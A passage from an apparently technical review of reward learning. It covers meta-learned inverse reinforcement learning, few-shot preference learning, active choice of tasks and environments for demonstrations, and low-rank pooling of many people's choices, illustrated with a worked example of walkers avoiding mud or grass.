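Yu and colleagues tested PEMIRL in a maze where a point had to get around a barrier to reach a target. They trained on 100 tasks and tested on 30. They gave the learner one demonstration of a new target, then moved the barrier so that the demonstrated path no longer worked. New agents trained on the inferred reward scored −9.0, compared with −5.4 for an expert. PEMIRL's own policy scored −28.9 without further training because it still headed for the wrong side. Agents trained on the reward from ordinary adversarial IRL, which learned an average reward from all the demonstrations together, scored −29.1.

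The researchers also trained a simulated four-legged robot, then disabled its two front legs. A new agent trained on PEMIRL's reward scored 152.6, compared with 331.2 for an expert and −46.8 for PEMIRL's existing policy. The only two tasks were walking forwards and backwards, so the experiment tested the reward under new dynamics rather than with a new goal.

In PEMIRL, a demonstration can only select a reward that the trained network can already produce. If *m* encodes only the position of the target, no value of *m* will make the agent avoid mud. MandRIL can keep adjusting the network's weights as more demonstrations arrive, so it may eventually learn a reward unlike any of the earlier ones.

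### Fewer comparisons for a new robot task

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, used the same inner and outer steps with comparisons, replacing the maximum-entropy loss with the Bradley-Terry cross-entropy. They trained on ten tasks from Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark that Glazer and colleagues used. Each task had 25 variations with different starting and target positions, which gave 250 reward functions. For each function, a program answered 6,000 comparisons using the true reward.

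They then tested the method on six new tasks, including opening a drawer and pressing a button. While the agent practises a new task, the system periodically collects comparisons between pairs of clips, choosing pairs for which the predictions of three reward networks differ. After each batch of comparisons, it resets the networks to their pre-trained weights and adapts them again to all the comparisons so far. Results were worse when the researchers continued from the latest weights instead.

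The baseline was PEBBLE, which learns each reward from scratch. With a twentieth of PEBBLE's original budget of comparisons (1,250 instead of 25,000 for opening a drawer), the pre-trained method eventually did as well as an agent trained on the true reward in every task except pressing a button. In three of the tasks, it did nearly as well with half that reduced budget. PEBBLE learned no useful behaviour with so few comparisons, and even with its full budget it did no better overall than the pre-trained method.

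These savings don't count the 1.5 million comparisons from the earlier tasks. If people had answered all of them, and each new task saved 23,750 comparisons, it would take about 63 new tasks to save as many comparisons as the earlier tasks used. Hejna and Sadigh didn't need people to answer the earlier comparisons because they knew the rewards for those tasks.

They also tested the method with real people. One experienced user taught a simulated robot to close a window, a task PEBBLE could not learn from the same user's answers. In a simpler task with a two-jointed arm, four users each gave 48 answers per method, and pre-training helped all of them. Performance began to fall when fewer than about 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. With the method, a physical robot arm using policies trained in simulation stopped about 6 cm from its target on average, compared with 10.5 to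 12.9 cm for PEBBLE. This was still outside the 2.5 cm the researchers had set as their standard for success.

### Why more earlier tasks can require more answers

Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, found a drawback to adding earlier tasks. They simulated a robot arm carrying objects near a stove, a laptop or a person. One baseline learned several rewards jointly, using a shared network that reduced the robot's state to seven numbers and a separate set of weights on those numbers for each reward. They tried 10, 25 and 50 training rewards, and a version with only one. Adding rewards increased the number of comparisons needed to find a shared summary that gave accurate results for all of them.

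This may seem to contradict Baxter's theory of shared features, in which adding tasks reduces the number of examples needed from each. But the theory also implies that the total rises. If each of *n* tasks needs about *k* + *W*/*n* examples, all of them together need

$$n\left(k+\frac{W}{n}\right) = nk + W$$

Suppose *k* is 10 and *W* is 1,000, as in the earlier example. Ten tasks then need 110 examples each, or 1,100 in total, while fifty tasks need only 30 each but 1,500 in total. A designer who can collect only 1,100 examples has enough for ten tasks but not for fifty, which would get 22 each.

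In one experiment, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues divided 100 comparisons among the training rewards. With 10 rewards, the learner had ten comparisons for each, but with 50 it had only two from which to estimate seven weights. The researchers then tested how well the shared network could learn ten new rewards, and the versions trained on one or ten rewards usually did best. In another experiment, the learner had 300 comparisons, and the versions trained on 10 and 25 rewards did best in most environments.

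The earlier variance formula favoured taking one reading from each of 100 fields. In that example, the learner had to estimate only the average penalty for mud, not separate weights for each field.

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues found that more comparisons were needed as the number of training rewards grew, but they measured this on the training rewards, not on new ones. Getting 50 rewards right is harder than getting one right, so part of the rise would occur even if the shared summary were equally good. Their tests on new rewards used fixed totals of 100 and 300 comparisons, so they don't show how many comparisons the larger sets of training rewards would need to give the best results.

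The researchers' own method doesn't need earlier rewards. It starts with features such as the distance to the stove, and uses people's answers about how the context changes each one. For instance, the distance may not matter when the stove is off. After 100 such answers for each feature that depended on context, five ordinary comparisons were enough for the learner to rank 75% to 86% of test pairs correctly under a new reward. The best joint baseline ranked 65% to 75% correctly. The lead was 6 to 15 percentage points when only one feature depended on context, but the method had an advantage in those tests because it was given the identity of that feature. When all three features depended on context, the lead was 4 to 9 points.

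### Using recordings of earlier tasks

MandRIL and PEMIRL both need access to the earlier tasks' environments during training. Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, point out that this is often impractical. For example, a laboratory may have recordings of robots cleaning many differently furnished rooms but be unable to recreate the rooms. Their method, MPG, uses recordings of earlier tasks and a few demonstrations of the new one, and the agent practises only in the new task's environment.

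The learned reward has two parts:

$$\tilde R = d(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\big[p(s_t)-p(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The first part, *d*, comes from a discriminator that takes a demonstration and a single step and estimates the probability that the step came from an expert doing the demonstrated task. Liu and Zhang train it on pairs from the same task and on mismatched pairs, in which the step comes from another task. They also use the agent's own steps as negative examples. The discriminator can then learn from the earlier tasks how a demonstration relates to expert behaviour, and apply this to the new task.

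The second part uses *p*, an estimate of how many steps the agent is from a state the expert would visit. Training sets *p* to zero in expert states and makes it as large as possible elsewhere, but penalises it if it falls by more than a fixed amount ζ in one step. If the agent can reach an expert state in three steps, *p* should therefore be at most 3ζ. The agent gets a positive reward for moving closer to expert states and a negative one for moving away. This is meant to help with a weakness Szot and colleagues found in adversarial IRL, where the reward gave little guidance to an agent far from the demonstrations.

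Liu and Zhang tested MPG on maze navigation, block stacking and robot manipulation, comparing it with the best of nine baselines for each task. MPG's average success rate was 81.2%, while the best baselines averaged 56.5%.

The agent trains alongside the reward, so a high success rate doesn't show that the finished reward could train a new agent. The discriminator's mistakes can also spread to *p*. If the discriminator is confident enough that one of the agent's steps is expert behaviour, MPG trains *p* as if that state came from an expert. A confident error could therefore lead the agent back to the wrong place.

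### New tasks unlike the earlier ones

Earlier tasks can mislead the learner if the new reward is unlike any of theirs. Suppose the new walker has hay fever, so her true penalties are 3 for grass and 0 for mud. In the muddy field she makes the same choice as the walker who minds only mud, so a learner that starts from 3 for mud and 0 for grass again ends with 3.2 and 0.2. It then sends her across two patches of dry grass, losing 2, and the long way around two patches of bare mud, losing 4. The learner that started from zero and ended with 1.5 for each would also lose 2 on dry grass, but nothing on bare mud.

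More examples can correct this if they come from the right tasks. Suppose the learner gets one example of her avoiding dry grass and takes two more gradient steps. The grass penalty rises to just over 2, which is enough for the learner to choose the right route there. The mud penalty stays at 3.2, so the learner will still avoid bare mud until it gets an example of her crossing some.

Researchers have done little to test how far outside the range of the earlier tasks these methods still work. Hejna and Sadigh expect learning from scratch to do better than adaptation when the new task is very different, but they didn't measure this. In one of their tests, a simulated runner had to learn a target speed of 1.5 metres per second after pre-training on ten speeds from 0.25 to 2.75. About 100 comparisons were enough, and PEBBLE did much worse even with 1,000, but the new speed was in the middle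 of the earlier range.

Hejna and Sadigh saw a possible drawback of pre-training when a person taught the robot to close a door. The robot could succeed just by slamming its arm into the door, but the pre-trained reward encouraged it to grasp the handle first. They suggest that this is why PEBBLE made progress on this task, although it had failed to learn to close a window.

Xu and colleagues' tests with new objects and new houses went further, because the network had to interpret unfamiliar images, but the tasks were still of the same kind. In SpriteWorld, the expert always preferred dirt to grass and avoided two of the three objects, so the tests don't show what would happen with an expert who preferred grass.

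Many variations of a few tasks don't solve this problem. Hejna and Sadigh's 250 rewards came from only ten kinds of task, and they tested six new kinds. Even if they had drawn the six at random and the method had succeeded on all of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate for new kinds of task would be 39%. They actually chose the six to include some of the hardest tasks from earlier work on PEBBLE.

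A designer can test whether earlier tasks are misleading by leaving one kind of task, such as those involving doors, out of pre-training. The learner then adapts its reward to a door task from a few examples, and the designer compares this reward with one learned from scratch on the same examples. If the reward learned from scratch does better, the remaining tasks are a poor guide to door tasks.

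## Choosing which tasks to learn from

A walker who minds only mud and one with hay fever take the same route through a muddy field, so a learner can tell them apart only by watching them in a different field. Each extra field takes more of the person's time, so a learner that can influence which field comes next should pick one where it will learn something new from the person's choice.

### Finding a task on which plausible rewards disagree

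Most methods for choosing tasks repeat the same loop. The learner keeps a set of rewards that are still plausible and looks for a task where the best behaviour depends on which of them is correct. It then updates the set using the person's feedback on that task. The binary search by Amin and colleagues follows this loop and lets the learner build almost any task, whereas the methods below choose from a limited range.

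Some learners keep a set of plausible rewards. The learner in *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) computes confidence intervals that contain the plausible rewards, then explores the parts of the environment where it would learn most. Other learners give each reward a probability. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses demonstrations in small grid worlds by their expected information gain, which is the learner's uncertainty before the demonstration minus its average uncertainty afterwards. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits. It is 1 bit for two equally likely rewards and zero when the learner is certain.

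Suppose a learner is given that a walker's reward falls by 1 each minute. It assigns equal probability to two reward functions, one that also subtracts 3 for each mud patch she crosses and one that subtracts 3 for each grass patch instead. It can watch her in one of three fields, each with a 6-minute route across two patches and a longer route that avoids all patches.

| Patches on the short route | Clean route | Best route if she minds mud | Best route if she minds grass | Expected information gain |
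|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muddy grass | 10 minutes | Clean | Clean | 0 bits |
| Dry grass | 10 minutes | Short | Clean | 0.66 bits |
| Dry grass | 30 minutes | Short | Short | Almost 0 bits |

The learner learns nothing from her choice in the first field. In the second, a walker who follows the Bradley-Terry model takes the short route 98% of the time if she minds mud and 12% of the time if she minds grass. If she takes it, the probability that she minds mud rises from 50% to 89%, and if she doesn't, it falls to 2%. The third field also has dry grass, but almost anyone would cross it to save 24 minutes. A useful task has to contain the right features and make the choice between routes close enough.

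### Environment design for inverse reinforcement learning

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose environments by regret instead of information. In each round, the learner picks an environment, an expert demonstrates the task there, and the learner updates its estimate of the reward. The environment *T* that it picks is the solution to

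$$\max_{T}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[V^*_{R,T}-V^{\pi}_{R,T}\big]$$

The difference in brackets is the regret of policy π in environment *T* if the true reward is *R*. The learner averages this regret over the possible rewards, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, to get the Bayesian regret. In each environment, it finds the policy with the lowest Bayesian regret, which is always the best policy for the average reward. It then picks the environment where this minimum is largest.

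In the field of dry grass with the 10-minute clean route, the short route loses nothing if the walker minds mud and 2 if she minds grass, an average of 1. The clean route loses 4 if she minds mud and nothing if she minds grass, an average of 2. The lowest Bayesian regret in this field is therefore 1. In the other two fields it is zero, because one route is best under both rewards. The rule therefore picks the dry-grass field, as expected information gain does.

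The two rules can disagree, because information gain also counts uncertainty that has no effect on behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that it wastes demonstrations to learn about states that no good policy would visit. Their rule also avoids impossible environments, because if walls block every route to the goal, all policies do equally badly and the regret is zero. They prove that once the highest Bayesian regret reaches zero, the average reward leads to optimal behaviour in every available environment, provided the true reward is among those the learner considers plausible.

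The learner also has to combine demonstrations from different environments. For small problems, the researchers use Bayes' rule:

$$P(R \mid \text{data}) \propto P(R)\prod_{i}\;\prod_{(s,a)\in\tau_i}\pi_{R,T_i}(a \mid s)$$

Here τ<sub>*i*</sub> is the demonstration in environment *T<sub>i</sub>*, and the last term is the probability that a slightly noisy expert with reward *R* would take action *a* in state *s* of that environment. For larger problems, they extend adversarial IRL. All environments share the reward network *g*, but each has its own policy and network *h*, because how promising a state is depends on the dynamics. Adversarial IRL doesn't give a probability for each reward, so the learner also fits a separate reward to each environment and treats these rewards as equally likely when it chooses the next environment.

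### Results in mazes and with simulated robots

In the maze test, an expert headed for the nearest of three goals while avoiding lava. The learner could move walls but not the goals or the lava, and saw two demonstrations in each maze. After three mazes it chose itself, it had found all three goals and the strips of lava. A learner that always saw the same maze found only the nearest goal, because the expert had no reason to go to the others. A learner that saw randomly placed walls didn't find all the goals either, and the walls sometimes shut the expert in. In another layout, eight random mazes weren't enough even when the researchers excluded those that blocked the expert.

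The researchers then used a continuous maze and several simulated robots. They added walls to the maze, or changed gravity and the robots' bodies, to make 20 environments for demonstrations and 10 others for testing. Each learner saw 50 demonstrations, either all in the original environment or spread over several environments (ten for the maze and five for the robots). The researchers trained new agents on the learned rewards and scored them on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert performance. The table gives scores in the test environments, with standard errors.

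| Task | One environment | Several random environments | Several chosen environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 52 ± 7 | 53 ± 12 | 71 ± 2 |
| Hopper (one-legged robot) | 34 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 52 ± 4 |
| Half Cheetah | 16 ± 7 | 40 ± 11 | 35 ± 13 |
| Swimmer | 44 ± 8 | 53 ± 5 | 69 ± 12 |

Using several random environments instead of one raised the average score over the four tasks by 14 points, from 36.5 to 50.5. Choosing the environments by regret instead of at random added about 6 more. The chosen environments did better in the maze and Swimmer, but each of those gains is less than 1.5 times its standard error. Random environments did slightly better in Hopper and Half Cheetah. The results support using several environments more strongly than they support choosing them by regret.

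In the continuous maze, a learner that saw only one environment did not improve significantly with more demonstrations. When the learner could choose a new environment after every five demonstrations, its performance rose steadily, reaching about 65% of the expert's after 25. The researchers also deliberately included a useless environment, in which the agent couldn't move, and the learner avoided it.

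Learning a reward wasn't always the best approach. In Swimmer, a policy that copied the expert's actions scored 130 in the test environments, well above the policies trained on any learned reward. Choosing environments also takes a lot of computation, since the learner has to train policies for every reward it has learned so far in every environment it considers. Doubling the number of rounds roughly quadruples the number of policies, and five rounds with a simulated robot took half a day to a day on one machine.

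The same idea works when a person writes the reward. He and Dragan choose environments where the designer's current reward is likely to have high regret, so that she can see it fail and revise it. Their method needs a realistic range of environments to choose from, and they consider finding such a range an open problem.

### CRED and environments for preference questions

A demonstration usually requires an environment that someone can act in. To answer a preference question, a person only has to look at two routes, so the computer can invent the environment. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this to choose the environment and the two routes together.

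CRED assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and keeps a probability distribution over the weights. It samples many sets of weights, selects the ones that differ most from each other, and finds the best route under each. It then picks the pair of routes with the highest expected information gain. An outer search repeats this in different environments, for instance with gravel in place of grass, using the results so far to decide which environment to try next. The person sees the pair with the highest expected information gain across the environments tried.

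The researchers tested CRED with ten simulated users in three tasks. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the true and learned rewards over a grid of feature values. CRED reached 0.998 for a moon lander, 0.979 for a robot carrying coffee over a cluttered table and 0.906 for a delivery robot. A method that showed routes based on its current average reward in one fixed environment levelled off at about 0.6. A method that generated routes as CRED does but chose environments at random was also less accurate. Only one random method kept up with CRED, and only in the delivery task. It used random routes that didn't have to reach the goal.

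In the user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. The researchers told them to prefer keeping the coffee away from electronics in the table task and avoiding asphalt roads in the delivery task, with a note that grass might use more energy. The results table gives the median correlation between each learned reward and the reward the researchers had written to match these instructions.

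| Method | Table | Delivery |
|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| Random routes in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Routes from the current average reward, fixed environment | 0.51 | 0.38 |

CRED's advantage was significant in every comparison except with random environments in the table task. The gap between the two methods' medians there (0.22) was as large as in the delivery task, where it was significant, but the test uses each person's difference between the methods, which the medians don't show. Both methods had a few outliers, perhaps because some people didn't follow the instructions. People found CRED's questions easier, rating them 6 out of 7 compared with 4.5 for the random method.

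The random method differed from CRED in its routes as well as its environments, so the user study can't show how much the choice of environment helped. The correlations also depend on how people understood the instructions. In the researchers' reward, which also penalised the length of the route, crossing asphalt was twice as bad as crossing the same distance of grass. The instructions didn't specify this, so someone who disliked grass more than asphalt could have answered consistently and still had a low correlation.

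In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025) used simulated users to test whether rewards learned with an earlier version of the method worked on new maps. After learning on one grid map and imagined variations of it, agents fell short of the best possible reward by 0.7% on three other maps, compared with 4.4% for the best baseline. On real street maps, the shortfalls were 0.01% and 0.33% respectively. Neither choosing environments nor generating routes from different possible rewards was enough on its own to beat the best baseline. A new environment is of little use if the two routes shown in it don't reveal how the plausible rewards differ.

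### Choosing the question put to a designer

Even when the environment is fixed, a learner can choose what to ask about it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of Alice, who is writing a reward for a program that books flights. She would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She penalises price and stops but forgets to penalise overnight flights. The program still correctly picks a $7 nonstop flight, so she doesn't notice the mistake. Inverse reward design, which treats her reward as evidence of what she wants, can infer only that the $7 flight is the best one available.

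Active inverse reward design asks her about the flights she wouldn't choose. It offers her two rewards, one that would pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would pick an $8 daytime flight. She chooses the second, so the learner can infer that avoiding a night flight matters more to her than saving $2. In general, the learner picks a small set of rewards with the highest expected information gain and asks her which one leads to the best behaviour in the training environment. It can also fix most of the weights and ask her to set the remaining one or two.

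The researchers tested this with simulated designers, one training environment and 100 test environments. In one task the program chose among 100 flights with 20 features each, and in the other an agent moved around a grid with 20 objects. Questions with many options gave lower regret at first, but questions with few options did better than ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five had been asked. Choosing the questions helped most in the later rounds, when a random question was unlikely to address the little uncertainty left. The researchers didn't test whether real designers can answer such questions accurately. Better questions also can't reveal the weight of a feature that is absent from the training environment.

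### Short assembly tasks that predict longer ones

Researchers sometimes choose a short task to save the person from demonstrating a longer one. A robot that hands parts to a worker needs to predict what the worker will do next, and people assemble things in different orders. In *Towards Transferring Human Preferences from Canonical to Actual Assembly Tasks* (Nemlekar, Guan and colleagues, 2022), 19 people assembled a small set of parts in six steps and a model aeroplane in 17. The researchers designed the short task by hand to include actions with every combination of high and low physical and mental effort. They applied IRL to each person's order in the short task to learn weights for effort and for keeping the same part or tool, then used these weights to predict each step of the aeroplane assembly.

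The predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for picking randomly among the possible actions. Random weights on the same features gave 82.8%, so learning each person's weights from the short task added only about 4 percentage points. The benefit was clearest at the first step, where the learned weights predicted the right action for 11 of the 19 people, while random guessing would be right a third of the time.

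Nemlekar, Sivagnanadasan and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Source Tasks for Transfer Learning of Human Preferences*, automated the choice of the short task. They group possible weights by the behaviour those weights produce in the task. If everyone has to follow the same order, all the weights fall into one group and a demonstration reveals nothing about them. Their first score for a task is its expected information gain, which is high when there are many groups of similar size.

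The second score measures only the information that matters for the longer task. For each possible set of weights, it finds the share of its group in the short task that would also behave the same way in the long one, then averages these shares. In the example of the two walkers, if the long task is another field of muddy grass, the first muddy field scores a perfect 1, even though it provides no information about which walker is which. If the long task is a field of dry grass with a 10-minute clean route, the muddy field scores only 0.5.

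The researchers tested the first score online with 22 people playing an assembly game. Demonstrations in the best six-action task led to correct predictions for 42% of the steps in a 14-action task, compared with 36% for the worst. The comparison was weak because the worst task forced everyone to follow the same order. Many participants also changed their preferences between tasks.

In the study of the second score, 19 people assembled real parts with a robot's help. Both short tasks let people do the actions in any order. After learning from the high-scoring task, the learner predicted 81% of the steps in the 17-action aeroplane assembly, compared with 75% after the low-scoring task, a significant difference. In the low-scoring task, all the actions that needed the same tool also needed the same part, so the learner couldn't tell whether someone preferred to keep using the same tool or the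 same part. The studies compared high-scoring tasks only with low-scoring ones, so they don't show that choosing tasks by score works better than having a careful designer choose them.

### When the learner's assumptions are wrong

A learner that starts out too confident in the wrong reward may not choose the tasks that would correct it. Suppose it assigns a 99% probability to the walker minding grass, when she actually minds mud. The field of dry grass with the 10-minute clean route now has an expected information gain of only 0.03 bits, so the learner may well choose another task first. Even if it chooses that field and she takes the short route, the probability it assigns to her minding mud rises only from 1% to about 8%.

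Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address this problem for robots that have already seen demonstrations. Their method works out which features the person taught well and which she neglected. It keeps what it learned about the well-taught features, discards what it inferred about the rest, and chooses preference questions as usual. The questions therefore focus on the neglected features, and the robot tells the person to pay attention to them. In simulation, this beat the standard approach by up to 30.8% with few questions. In a user study, the corrected starting belief and the explanations each significantly improved the learned rewards.

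Choosing tasks also relies on a model of how a person's rewards lead to their choices. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that even a tiny error in this model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. In its experiments, though, the inferred reward became steadily more accurate as the model improved. According to theory summarised in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a learner that assumes optimal behaviour has no margin for error, while one that allows for Bradley-Terry noise can tolerate a range of departures from its model.

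A missing feature is harder to deal with. If nettles aren't among the learner's features, none of the rewards it considers penalises them, so it never chooses a field to find out about them. In the model aeroplane task, one person left the propeller hub until last, apparently for fear of breaking the propellers. Nemlekar and colleagues had no feature for fragility and predicted that the person would attach the hub earlier.

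In simulations of moral choices, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) found that accuracy fell as the number of missing features rose, and that the advantage of chosen questions over random ones after 30 comparisons also shrank. The learner may also show no sign of the problem. When Mindermann and colleagues gave a simulated designer a reward that depended on combinations of features, a learner that assumed a weighted sum became confident but still had high regret in the test environments. Including some random tasks gives a designer a chance to notice behaviour that none of the candidate rewards can explain.

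### Why test tasks need a separate draw

The tasks a learner chooses are not a random sample of those the agent will face, so the error rate on them is misleading. Suppose 5% of all fields have dry grass, but the learner chooses such fields half the time. A reward that fails only on dry grass would fail in 50% of the chosen fields, ten times its true error rate. The chosen tasks can also understate the error rate. Because the learner never seeks out nettles, a reward that ignores them could pass in every chosen field and still fail wherever nettles are common.

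Designers therefore need to draw test tasks at random from the tasks the agent will face, and keep them out of the pool the learner chooses from. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested learned rewards both on the pool and on a separate test set. In Hopper, rewards learned from chosen environments scored 63 on the pool, against 59 for random environments, but 52 against 56 on the test set. Both differences are within the margin of error, but a designer who looked only at the pool would have seen a small advantage that was absent on the test set.

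## Pooling many people who each gave little data

A learner can choose the next task only while someone is still willing to answer. Often the data have already been collected, and each person contributed only a little. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of closing a train line. Each affected commuter will pick a new route, and commuters differ in how much they mind slow, expensive or crowded journeys. A planner who wants to predict the new routes may have records of each commuter on only a few lines, but records of other commuters cover the rest.

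Tran and colleagues treat each person as a task with its own reward. Everyone acts in the same environment, and the learner uses other people's choices to infer what one person's choices don't show.

### Three walkers and two patterns

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara walk through three kinds of field. In each field they can take a clean 10-minute route or a 6-minute route across two patches, and each minute lowers their reward by 1. The table gives the log-odds of the short route, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the clean route's. Under the Bradley-Terry model, this equals the short route's reward minus the clean route's.

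| Walker | Penalty per patch | Bare mud | Muddy grass | Dry grass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Mud 3, grass 0 | −2 | −2 | 4 |
| Ben | Mud 0, grass 3 | 4 | −2 | −2 |
| Cara | Mud 1.5, grass 1.5 | 1 | −2 | not seen |

The learner is given only the choices, not the penalties, and has no data on Cara in a field of dry grass. In the other two fields, her log-odds are halfway between Ann's and Ben's. If the same is true for dry grass, her missing entry is 1, halfway between 4 and −2, so she would take the short route 73% of the time. This matches what her penalties imply. A learner given the relevant features could have worked this out from Cara's choices alone. Tran and colleagues' method needs no list of features, because it uses Ann's and Ben's data to fill in the missing entry.

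In general, the method assumes that

$$\Theta_i(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

Here Θ<sub>*i*</sub>(*s*, *a*) is person *i*'s log-odds for action *a* in state *s*, relative to a fixed reference action. Each φ<sub>*j*</sub> is a pattern that everyone shares, and *W<sub>ij</sub>* is its weight for person *i*. The learner estimates the patterns and weights together by maximising the probability of the observed choices, with a penalty on large values. A table that fits this formula has rank at most *k*, so researchers call the method low-rank.

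The formula is an approximation because planning several steps ahead is nonlinear. Even if everyone's reward is a weighted sum of four features, describing their log-odds may take more than four patterns. Tran and colleagues found that accuracy fell gradually with too few patterns and levelled off with too many.

### From choices to rewards

In a field with one choice to make, log-odds are the same as differences in reward. Over many steps, a choice also reflects where the action leads. The learner separates the two using Cao and colleagues' equation, which gives the reward for an action from its probability π and the long-run values *v* of the states (here with λ = 1). One environment leaves *v* open, so Tran and colleagues add an assumption. In their experiments, it is that a person's rewards for the available actions average zero in every state. Averaging the equation over the *A* actions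 then gives

$$v(s) = \frac{1}{A}\sum_{a}\Big[-\ln\pi(a|s) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,v(s')\Big]$$

where *P* gives the probabilities of the next state. This has exactly one solution for *v*, and therefore gives one reward.

This assumption matters when the environment changes. Suppose a commuter dislikes a crowded carriage whatever she does inside it. Her rewards there average less than zero, so the learner has to attribute her dislike to the actions that led her into the carriage. If the line closes and those actions now lead somewhere else, the learned reward still penalises them. Tran and colleagues suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

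The equations are linear in ln π, so the learner can solve them once for each pattern and mix the results, rather than solving them once for each person. With the number of patterns fixed, computing time grew roughly as the number of people to the power 0.21, so 128 people took about 1.8 times as long as 8. The time for methods that fit each person separately grew almost in proportion to the number of people.

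Tran and colleagues get this saving by using a different estimator from the one their theory covers. Probabilities must add up to 1, so a log-probability is the log-odds minus a normaliser, the logarithm of the sum of *e*<sup>Θ</sup> over all actions. When patterns are mixed, their normalisers don't mix in the same proportions. On bare mud the normaliser is 0.13 for Ann and 4.02 for Ben, but Cara's is 1.31 rather than the halfway value of 2.07. The theory uses each person's exact normaliser, which can mean solving the equations separately for everyone. The experiments leave the normaliser out, which makes no difference if actions don't affect the next state but can otherwise change the learned reward.

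The researchers also compared the shortcut with the exact version 12 times. Each recovered the reward better in five comparisons, and the other two showed no clear difference. The shortcut seems to have done little harm in these environments, but the guarantee does not cover it. The guarantee also assumes a finite list of states and known dynamics, whereas the practical method uses neural networks and estimates the long-run values from recorded transitions.

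### Who has to visit each state

Other people's data can fill the gaps only if the people who visit each state span all the shared patterns between them. If the learner had seen Ann but not Ben on dry grass, Cara's entry would be halfway between 4 and an unknown number, and a thousand more visits by Ann wouldn't help. Cara must also visit enough states to reveal her own mix of the patterns. If the learner had seen her only on muddy grass, where Ann and Ben behave alike, it couldn't tell which of them she resembled.

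Tran and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient:

$$c_0 = \min_{\Delta}\;\frac{\sum_{i,s} d_{i,s}\,\lVert\Delta_{i,s}\rVert^2}{\sum_{i,s}\lVert\Delta_{i,s}\rVert^2}$$

Δ is a table of possible errors in the log-odds, and *d<sub>i,s</sub>* is the share of the data that comes from person *i* in state *s*. The minimum covers only the kinds of error that the fitting method is likely to make, given that the true table is low-rank. If *c*<sub>0</sub> is zero, the fitted table could contain an error that no observation would reveal. If *c*<sub>0</sub> is positive, the upper bound on the total error is proportional to 1/*c*<sub>0</sub> and shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the total number of decisions. The upper bound on regret in a new environment is proportional to the total error.

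The paper gives an example with two people, two states and one pattern, in which one person never visits one of the states. The coefficient is still at least 1/76, so with enough data the learner recovers both people's rewards. If the data covered all four combinations of person and state equally, the coefficient would be 1/4, so the missing combination makes the guarantee much weaker for the same amount of data.

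An experiment tested whether it matters who visits a state, as well as how many visits it gets. In some states, the researchers deleted observations from the people who contributed most to one direction of the shared patterns. In other states, they deleted the same number of observations without targeting anyone. The error in the targeted direction grew steadily as they deleted more, and the extra error was concentrated there.

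### Results with 100 to 10,000 decisions per person

Tran and colleagues tested the method with simulated people in three environments. In FourRooms, eight people with different colour preferences collect coloured objects in a grid of four rooms. In Highway, five drivers differ in how they value speed, following distance, lane changes and collisions. In RecSim, eight users of a recommender system click on one of ten items or skip them all. The items cover four topics, and each topic loses its appeal after five to eight clicks.

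The researchers measured the correlation between learned and true rewards separately for states a person had visited and states only others had visited. They report that the method recovered rewards in both, but that it outperformed every other method, from 100 to 10,000 decisions per person, in the states the person had not visited. The table gives correlations for those states. One competing method sorts people into groups and learns a reward for each group. With one group, everyone gets the same reward, and with as many groups as people, this method comes close to fitting each person separately.

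| Environment | Decisions per person | One group | As many groups as people | Low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 100 | 0.04 | −0.17 | 0.71 |
| Highway | 10,000 | 0.09 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| FourRooms | 100 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| FourRooms | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| RecSim | 100 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| RecSim | 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.72 |

In Highway, separate models nearly matched the low-rank method once they had 10,000 decisions per driver, enough to cover most of the situations on the road, but they didn't in FourRooms or RecSim. A RecSim user who mostly clicks on one topic rarely reaches the states that follow many clicks on another, however long the recording. With only 100 decisions per person, the low-rank method did better in RecSim (0.40) than nearly separate models did with 10,000 (0.29). Giving everyone the same reward failed in all three environments because it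 ignored how people differ.

These correlations may depend heavily on who is in the pool. In another test, on eight RecSim users with randomly drawn preferences, the low-rank method reached a correlation of 0.74 after 100 decisions from each user.

To measure regret in a changed environment, the researchers made each RecSim user's favourite topic appear less often among the recommendations. This pushed users towards states they had rarely or never visited. A policy that copied the user's past choices was competitive without this change, but it got worse as the change grew. For every extra 10% of the time spent in unvisited states, the returns from two existing IRL methods fell by 17.1 and 17.6 percentage points of the best possible return. The low-rank method showed no clear trend (a rise of 2.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 8.3).

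Only RecSim had this test. In the other two environments, ordinary behaviour already showed the features that mattered, so plausible changes didn't create a clear shift to unfamiliar states. All the people were simulated by programs whose choices followed the model the method assumes, and Tran and colleagues say they have yet to validate the method on real behaviour.

### Reward features for users of language models

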